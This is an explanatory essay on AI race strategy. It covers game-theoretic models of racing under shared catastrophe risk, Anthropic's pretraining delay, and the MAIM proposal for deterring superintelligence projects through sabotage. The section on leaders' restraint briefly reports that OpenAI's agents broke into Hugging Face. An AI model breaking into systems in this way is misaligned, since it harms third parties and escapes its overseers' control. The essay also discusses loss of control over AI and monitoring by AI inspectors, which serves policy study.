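Arguments for racing assume that someone else is racing or soon will be. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no public sign in China's words or actions that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI policy, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation.

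Chinese laboratories let anyone download the weights of their best public models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. That fits this account, since a state trying to build a monopoly in secret would have little reason to allow it. The laboratories may have stronger models that they have not released.

But the evidence is mostly about public behavior, and a government that wanted superintelligence would have good reasons to hide that. Chinese companies are only months behind the American leaders. They got there by competing for customers and prestige, without needing a state plan to dominate the world, and they would give Beijing a strong starting position if it changed its mind. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story takes hold.

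The United States has not consistently acted like a country in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, including by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed world domination was at stake would be unlikely to sell its rival such chips.

For policy, China's present aims matter less than how it would respond to an American slowdown. Amodei expects authoritarian states to keep developing AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the United States can influence what China does through cooperation and perhaps through carefully designed deterrence. Neither side has direct evidence, because the United States has never tried a slowdown that China could verify. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which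 Amodei welcomed. This is a small step, but two states in an all-out race would be less likely to take it.

### Whether leaders would spend a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both count on the leader to give up some of its advantage voluntarily. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the opposite in an open race. Citing the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", they suggest that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

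In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The pressure can affect even someone who takes the danger seriously. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, imagines a developer who thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if that developer builds it quickly and a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would leave the job to the competitor and lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Every competitor can reason the same way about the others, though they cannot all be right that AI is more likely to go well if they build it themselves.

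In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its models. He called six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

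The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. Lifland reports that the median delay to dangerous capabilities in the AI Futures Project's model is only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The figure is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The model also leaves out the value of better security, which could stop a rival from erasing the lead by theft, and of the staff who moved to alignment.

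If the estimate is roughly right, the delay also reduced Anthropic's lead only slightly. A leader can therefore do some safety work without giving up much of its lead, but the case does not show that a leader would make a large sacrifice. Some readers suspected that the company might have been due for a break between training runs anyway.

Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training for two weeks, only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify.

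Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, and he admits that this works best if Anthropic is in front. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that staying in front also pushes everyone else to hurry toward superintelligence. A country that leads in order to set safety standards would push its rivals in the same way.

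Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. By his own figures, the United States is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so using the whole lead would barely provide the one-year minimum. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, which is why the AI Futures Project thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

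Amodei proposes lengthening the lead with export controls, since China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. Aschenbrenner proposes using AI to do the safety work, which recursive self-improvement might speed up along with other research. But the researchers would have to trust the systems whose alignment they were trying to establish, and Lifland doubts that they could establish it within a year or two even with AI help.

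A rule for all American companies would do more than one company's restraint, because no company would lose ground to its domestic competitors. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if applied throughout the takeoff, would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

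The longer wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the United States has a twelve-month lead, it could adopt the rule and keep more than half of that lead. With only a six-month lead, it could still be ahead, but it might be by just one month unless China slowed down as well.

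## Does the risk of shared catastrophe stop states from racing?

A careless race to superintelligence could kill the winner's citizens along with everyone else's, so both sides might slow down without any agreement. Researchers have tested this idea with game theory, which models what each side would choose given what it expects the other to choose. Some conclude that the danger makes no difference, and others that each state should stop for its own sake. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether the rival will go ahead anyway and whether anyone can stop it.

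### A race in which the danger cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the bleakest answer. David Tan, a finance researcher who revised the paper in May 2026, models two states that are each able to deploy AGI and must decide when. It is a preemption game, meaning that moving first pays better. It has five quantities:

- V, the prize, is the value of a safe AGI.
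- π is the chance that the AGI is safe, which rises the longer states spend on safety research.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each state.
- I is what the first state invests in order to deploy.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the other state, and is close to 0 if the winner takes all.

The state that deploys first, the leader, expects a payoff of

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower expects

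F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines because an AI that escapes control harms both states, whichever one built it. Each state would rather lead than follow when L is greater than F, and in that comparison the catastrophe drops out. Setting L equal to F gives the prize at which the race begins:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

A state with no rival would ask only whether L is above zero. That gives a break-even prize, which does depend on the catastrophe:

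V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

If I is 1, S is 0 and π is 0.5, then V_P is 2 however bad a catastrophe would be, while V_S is 12 if D is 10 and 102 if D is 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy although they expect to lose by it. With a prize of 10 and D at 10, the leader expects to lose 1, but the follower expects to lose 5, so each state prefers to lead. In this model, making the catastrophe ten times worse widens the range of prizes for which states race at an expected loss, but does not slow the race.

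The region exists whenever V_P is below V_S. Multiplying out that inequality gives I(1 − S) < (1 − 2S)(I + (1 − π)D), which simplifies to

(1 − π)D > IS / (1 − 2S).

If the winner takes all, the right side is 0, so any risk of catastrophe is enough. Under Proposition 2, Tan prints a different condition that contains V. That condition does not follow, because V appears in neither threshold. Kapelko (2026) proved the correct version while extending the model in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. The error does not affect Tan's main result.

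The catastrophe term cancels only if both states are equally safe. A state that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a state gives itself a 50 percent chance of building a safe AGI and its rival 40 percent, a D of 5 lowers its threshold for racing from 2 to 1. A D of 10 lowers the threshold to 0, and the state would deploy even if the prize were worthless. The people most worried about catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their competitors. A state that thought its rival safer would have reason to wait, but few governments think that of an adversary.

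Tan also expects a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, to do little to slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of D. But a disaster would probably also make people think AI is less safe, which would lower π and so raise V_P. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, V_P would double to 4. By Tan's own formula, a warning shot would therefore slow the race a little, but a state that valued the prize at 10 would still race.

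### Charging the winner or sharing the prize

Both of Tan's remedies change the payoffs. The benchmark is a planner who counts both states' losses and would therefore wait until V reached (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 22 when D is 10.

Under the liability remedy, the leader deposits money before deploying and forfeits it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader pays, so this cost does not cancel out. A deposit of 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, would raise the racing threshold to the planner's 22. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, and that a state might gladly forfeit the money for dominance. A smaller deposit of 4 would still raise the threshold from 2 to 6. However, Kapelko points out that somebody must have the power to impose such rules, and no authority stands above the states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would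 arrange cooperation between AI developers and spend its fees on alignment research. Funding this research would backfire if it also made AI much more capable.

The other remedy is to promise the follower part of the prize. The share needed to remove the suicide region is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

With D at 10, the winner has to give away 5/11 of what it won, or about 45 percent, and V_P, V_S and the planner's threshold all come to 22. With D at 100, the share is 49.5 percent. So when the danger is severe, the winner has to give away almost half of what it won, and by then there may be nobody able to force it to.

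### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models an earlier stage, when two countries are still choosing how fast to develop AGI. Each picks a careful pace or an accelerated one. One country is certain to develop AGI first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 0.5 chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

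If its rival is careful, a country that accelerates has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If its rival is accelerating, it has the same expected gain with no additional loss, because both countries will lose c anyway. The danger cancels out as it does in Tan's model, but only if the rival has already decided to race.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the gain from accelerating is 24. The table shows what one country can expect when c is below 24 and when it is above.

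| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| This one accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| This one is careful alone | 26 | 6 |

With c at 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each when they could have had 60 by both being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. Mutual racing is also stable, because neither country wants to be the only careful one, so this is a coordination game. For mutual caution to be stable, the danger has to outweigh only the part of the advantage that accelerating would add, not the whole advantage of being first, which is 80 here.

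In a longer version, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI, and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Restraint then gets harder as AGI gets closer. Suppose c is 10 and each country sticks to one pace. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, restraint holds as long as careful development earns about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be 14.

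### What separates the two models

Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. In the RAND model countries can still decide whether to race, while in Tan's the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". That is a large assumption, and it enters the model because Tan includes payoffs for leading and following but none for both states holding back.

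Adding that case brings the models much closer together. Suppose each state gets 0 if neither deploys, and each is equally likely to come first if both try to deploy at once. The prize is 10, and the other values are unchanged.

| What the two states do | Payoff if D = 10 | Payoff if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| This one deploys alone | −1 | −46 |
| Both deploy | −3 | −48 |
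| This one holds back alone | −5 | −50 |

Against a rival that deploys, deploying is better by 2 in both columns, which is Tan's cancellation. Against a rival that holds back, deploying is worse by 1 in one column and by 46 in the other, so the suicide region has become a coordination game. If the prize were between V_S and the planner's threshold (12 and 22 when D is 10), a state would gain by deploying alone, but both states would expect to do worse if both deployed than if both held back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Above the planner's threshold there is no dilemma, because each state would expect more from a race than from mutual restraint. A larger D raises V_S, so in this version it widens the range in which restraint can be stable.

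A worse catastrophe also reduces how much the states need to trust each other. With D at 10, holding back is the better choice only if a state is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. With D at 100, it need only be about 4 percent sure. So Tan's conclusion holds if each side is practically certain that the other will deploy, but when the catastrophe is bad enough, even a small chance that the other will hold back is enough to overturn it.

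Tan's formulas leave out the harm of being dominated, which makes restraint look more attractive. Tan says the loser of the race loses its sovereignty, yet when S is 0, a follower whose rival builds a safe AGI gets 0, the same as if nobody had built one. If being dominated lowers the follower's payoff by a further 10, the confidence needed for restraint rises to about 82 percent when D is 10 and 9 percent when D is 100. Fear of losing therefore matters a great deal when the catastrophe looks moderate, and much less when it looks enormous.

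In a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher similarly argues that the race becomes a coordination game once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom. This threshold is 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how bad losing would be. One commenter objected that leaders may value winning very highly for personal reasons, since superintelligence might save them from dying of old age. That would raise W and make them more willing to gamble.

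Even in a coordination game, each side needs reason to believe that the other is holding back, so Abraham and colleagues stress ways for states to check each other's commitments. Tan thinks that checking helps early on, when it shows that a rival is years away from success, but that near the end, a state that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

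Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that a state might stop racing even if it doesn't trust its rival at all. Most of them are philosophers, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If humans lose control of the AI, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none.

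A state's chance of winning depends on Δ, the capability gap between the two states, and σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states choose the same policy, the one in front wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses improves its odds by an amount that depends on B = 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins about 82 percent of the time.

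A state should pause when its rival pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1

and should pause even when its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1,

where P is now that state's own chance of winning when both do the same. The table gives the results for several cases.

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses: C at least | Pause even if the rival races: C at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
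| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| State in front by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | any cost | 1.4 |
| State behind by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the top row, both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a coordination game like RAND's. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. A smaller prize for the winner or more uncertainty lowers both thresholds.

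The rows with a gap apply to plans for a national lead. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the state in front pauses and the one behind races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Over most of that range, two equal states could pause together if they trusted each other. The lead helps if C is between 3.6 and 8.9, because the state in front pauses whatever the other does, the state behind does best to pause too, and neither has to trust the other. In this model, a lead can therefore let a state slow down, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but only if the state behind is also quite afraid of losing control.

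In the model, a state gives up little by pausing, because it can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence. A lasting ban would give neither state the prize. If mutual restraint is worth 0 and the winner takes everything, racing alone stops being worthwhile only when C exceeds 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The forum post's formula gives the same number for a 15 percent chance of doom. This threshold is much higher than the 1.6 in the top row, but still modest for anyone who thinks that losing control could mean extinction.

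Whether states race then depends on how bad governments think losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues admit that there seems to be little room for a moratorium today but argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and President Biden's executive order on AI. This is weak evidence about how states would choose, because a government gives up little by signing a declaration, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

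### Rivals who can watch and respond

In the models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues, states decide once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two AI companies can change speed at any moment and see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, more slowly than the companies can advance AI capabilities. A disaster becomes possible once the more capable company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

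Both companies race if the danger is low and slow to the pace of safety research if it is high. In between, either pattern can last. As a rough guide, two equal companies do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the yearly risk from racing is greater than the extra profit growth from racing. If racing would raise profits by 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so a yearly risk above about 10 percent favors slowing down.

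Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its best model for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more profitable. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the fit is uncertain because the companies they study compete for a steady flow of profits and none can win outright. A state that expects the winner to dominate the world has a stronger reason to abandon restraint.

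### Adding the option to sabotage

In Tan's model, a state whose rival is about to deploy can only race or accept what follows. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that can retaliate can wait safely. If the waiting state gets a payoff of 0, the threshold for striking first becomes (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the earlier numbers, this threshold rises from 12 to 102 as the catastrophe worsens, so a worse catastrophe does deter in this case. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for general readers, concludes that deterrence cannot stop an AGI race.

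That conclusion leaves out the choice that Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize, which is to disable the rival's project before it succeeds. Suppose that sabotage works with probability q and costs K, including any retaliation, and that success returns both states to a payoff of 0. The follower's payoff becomes

F = (1 − q)(SπV − (1 − π)D) − K.

If the winner takes all, sabotage is better for the follower than acceptance when q(1 − π)D is greater than K. With q at 0.6, sabotage is better for any K below 3 when D is 10, and for any K below 30 when D is 100. The size of the catastrophe gives the follower a reason to stop the leader but no reason to race. Promising the follower a share of the prize weakens its reason to stop the leader, because successful sabotage would also destroy that share.

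Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation because a saboteur has to act before the AI works, when nobody can be sure that it will, whereas a nuclear power can respond after an attack. The leading state can expect to gain less from a project that others may sabotage, but whether that would stop a determined state depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed and how much harm each side is willing to accept.

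Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models sabotage between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding sudden "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology.

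## How is mutual sabotage supposed to deter a race?

A government that is losing an AI race could sabotage the leader's project instead of speeding up or accepting defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues based their March 2025 proposal, MAIM, on that option.

### The argument in four steps

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, through domination if the rival controls it and through an escaped AI if it does not.
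2. AI projects are easy to disable, because they depend on enormous data centers, a fragile supply of chips and companies with weak security.
3. A state that fears for its survival will therefore disable a rival's project before it reaches superintelligence.
4. Every state can foresee this. A bid for dominance would cost a fortune and end in sabotage, so states hold back.

If the opening claim is right, a rival can do little to reassure anyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Khoja, a researcher there, point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Better safety work would not help much either, since an AI that is less likely to escape is more useful for domination. Even allies would have reason to worry, because an escaped AI would threaten them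 too.

Fear of either domination by a rival or an escaped AI would give a government a motive for sabotage, and a government that fears neither has no motive. James Fearon doubts that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent, which weakens the first fear but not the second. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that leaders will be sure enough of either danger to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. This suggests that the means of sabotage would be ready, but a leader would still have to order their use.

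Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to disable because they currently need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Rivals could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

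Mutual sabotage is supposed to work through deterrence by denial, in which states hold back because they expect their projects to be stopped, so it depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. If a government values superintelligence at ten times the cost of the project and is confident of building it if nobody interferes, the attempt is worth making unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 percent. If it values superintelligence at a hundred times the cost, the threshold is 99 percent. A lower chance would deter a government that also fears losing control of its own AI. Still, when the prize looks enormous, successful sabotage has to be nearly certain, as the word "assured" implies, or the government has to fear losing more than its investment.

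States would refrain only from bids for dominance and would keep competing in other areas. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks suggested robotics, chips and drones as examples. His precedent is the Cold War, in which the superpowers remained rivals but stopped seeking a nuclear monopoly once both had the bomb.

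### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from mildest to most severe, and expect a state to escalate only as far as it needs to.

The lowest rung is espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is building and how close it is to finishing. Espionage disables nothing, but the other rungs depend on it. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending the MAIM paper, argued that stealing a model is a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft does narrow the gap, which may reassure a government that fears domination. It does not help one that fears an escaped AI, since two governments could then lose control of a dangerous model.

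The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers damage a project so that it fails or produces a weaker AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The target may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. This lowers the risk of a crisis but also weakens the deterrent, because a government that doesn't suspect sabotage learns nothing about its rival's determination and will probably try again.

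The third rung is an overt cyberattack, which visibly disrupts a data center or the services it relies on. The attacker gives up the protection of secrecy, and the target's leaders have to decide how to respond while their public watches. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at such attacks so that they never need to use missiles.

Physical strikes on data centers come fourth. Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview, because a state could achieve the same result by less hostile means. Such strikes have already happened, however. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, a British defense institute. The strikes disrupted banking and other digital services in the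 Emirates and the wider region.

Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) describes the attacks as apparently the first time anyone deliberately targeted data centers from the air. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran hit the Bahrain site on purpose because of its supposed role in enemy military and intelligence work, which conflicts with RUSI's account of stray debris. Either way, the attack shows that a state at war will treat data centers as targets. It is little evidence of whether a state at peace would bomb one to stop an AI project, especially on the territory of a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues are among those who doubt it would.

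On the top rung, the state turns to wider hostilities and threatens things unrelated to AI. The threat then shifts from mainly denial to deterrence by punishment, and it carries the same risks as any other confrontation between great powers.

### What would set it off

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to escalate when milder measures fail. Their proposal also needs a red line, so that everyone knows when sabotage becomes likely. Their main candidate is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation entirely on their own, disruption "would clearly be warranted". They reject "AGI" as a threshold because the word is too vague to guide anyone's behavior.

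Wildeford and Delaney object that AI progress includes no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A state can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify an attack. METR's study of Anthropic supports this objection, since it suggests that AI is already speeding up research that people still direct. As people direct less of it, it will not be obvious when recursive self-improvement began.

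Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified the threshold, and no rival seems eager to test it. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Rival governments could clarify their thresholds by talking, and if talking failed, a government could use a mild act of sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far.

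This is a good defense of vague threats in general, but the nuclear example is also evidence against MAIM. As Wildeford and Delaney note, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. A government considering a cyberattack on an American AI project would face the same uncertainty. Mild sabotage also works as a warning only if the target recognizes it as sabotage, so the quietest attacks are poor warnings.

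### A default condition rather than a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because they think it follows from AI projects being vulnerable and states having reason to fear them. The threat can exist without a signed agreement, as long as states recognize their situation.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In that older proposal, force would enforce a rule that governments had already accepted. Under MAIM, the threat exists before any rule and may lead to agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. Once they can, they have a reason to accept inspections, which are less dangerous than constant spying and sabotage. The minimal form of MAIM needs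 no new treaty, though the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether the original paper was predicting that states would behave this way or recommending it. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. The commenter who defended them separated the two claims. The prediction is that states can cripple one another's AI projects and will want to if the gap between them grows large. The recommendation is that states should keep their projects vulnerable even as technology makes them easier to protect.

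The prediction is only partly true so far. The vulnerability existed in 2025, but Hendrycks said in the interview that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was considering the idea yet. By the paper's reasoning, a threat cannot deter rivals who have not recognized it. A state could also recognize the threat and draw the wrong lesson. MIRI describes MAIM as limiting AI at home while using the threat of sabotage to make rivals do the same, but a government could keep the threat, drop the limits, and continue racing.

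### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks told an interviewer that he chose the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD. The resemblance has caused much confusion, because the two differ on most points.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival's AI project succeeds |
| What it destroys | The attacker's society | The AI project |
| Main kind of deterrence | Punishment | Denial |
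| Whether it matters who did it | Yes, because a state has to know whom to strike back at | No, because the project fails whoever sabotaged it |
| What triggers action | Missiles in flight | A judgment that a project has become too dangerous |
| What upsets the balance | Defenses that could stop retaliation | Data centers that nobody can disable |

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation". A state sabotages a project because it sees an imminent threat, even though it has not been attacked. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program and call it preemption, although it better fits the definition of prevention. The original paper is less clear, since its conclusion uses the phrase "retaliatory response".

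Sabotage has to come before the AI works, so it may hit a project that would never have succeeded. But the threat is easier to believe than MAD, because destroying a project is a much smaller act than destroying a society. Few people would expect a leader to sacrifice their own cities over a data center, but many would expect one to order a cyberattack. The smaller scale also makes the threat less frightening, since a country that loses a data center can build another, whereas no country could recover from the loss that MAD threatened.

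Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work:

- a clear red line;
- attacks that everyone can see coming;
- certainty about who attacked;
- forces that survive a first strike;
- retaliation that is very likely to succeed;
- weapons that stay under their owners' control;
- a shared understanding of all this.

They find that MAIM clearly lacks four of these and may lack the other three.

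Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test, and they are right about some of the features. A saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the target's project fails even if nobody learns who attacked it. The danger of losing control would make MAD less safe, but under MAIM it gives states another motive for sabotage. Denial still requires a recognizable threshold, knowledge of what the rival is doing, attacks that work, and a rival that expects them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on the second requirement, arguing that the difficulty of watching rivals could undermine the whole strategy.

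MAIM is also less mutual than its name suggests. Under MAD, each side could destroy the other, so each had something to lose by attacking. But if a state with missiles and hackers but no advanced AI project sabotaged a rival's project, the rival would have no AI project to sabotage in return. Such a state would be deterred only if it feared some other form of retaliation.

### Keeping the threat alive

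The superpowers took deliberate steps to preserve MAD. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles, so that neither could hope to attack and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM needs similar care, and propose several measures:

- States make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.
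- They build large data centers far from cities.
- They agree not to harden those data centers against attack.
- They show one another enough of their AI work to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.
- They let AI systems carry out inspections.
- They set up joint off-switches, with which they could halt a project without attacking it.

The advice to build data centers away from cities comes from nuclear strategy, in which planners on both sides eventually preferred to target military bases over cities. Hendrycks said in the interview that a data center may share its electricity supply with nearby residents, so sabotage near a city could leave many people without power. A remote site would limit the damage to the project.

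The model for openness is the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. Without something comparable, a nervous government might disable data centers that only run consumer chatbots. AI inspectors could go further than aircraft by examining the code and activity inside a data center. They would report only whether it was following the agreed rules, without revealing the host's secrets to foreign officials. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative, though by September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja considered the early research promising. Each side would still need to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

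The request that states leave their projects unprotected is the hardest to accept. The argument is that a government will suspect a bid for dominance if it sees a rival fortifying its project, and may attack before the defenses are finished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks also argued in the interview that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years and make American companies less competitive.

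Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, aims to keep advanced chips and the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other reckless actors, whom the threat of sabotage might not restrain. The third, competitiveness, means staying strong without a bid for superintelligence, for instance by making AI chips at home in case China invades Taiwan, where most of them are made.

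The aim of nonproliferation conflicts with the aim of keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. A company's security would have to be strong enough to stop a criminal gang from stealing its model but weak enough for a foreign intelligence agency to get in. That may have been workable when only governments had elite hackers, but the gap between gangs and agencies is narrowing as AI gives smaller groups the same skills.

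Some American security specialists want the United States to try to prevent the sabotage on which MAIM depends. *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the field published in July 2026, calls for a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. Washington would commit to responses such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties, and would set them out in a detailed, mostly classified plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public statement for adversaries. The agenda describes the lack of such a strategy as a significant gap.

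Wildeford and Delaney sketch a stronger version, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation. It would also preserve the chance of an outright American victory, which MAIM would require the United States to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja think a hidden, heavily fortified race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation.

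## Could states see a dangerous project in time?

A saboteur has to act before a rival's AI works, so the threat of sabotage deters only if states can tell when a project has become dangerous. In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that the United States and China would often get this wrong, which he called MAIM's observability problem.
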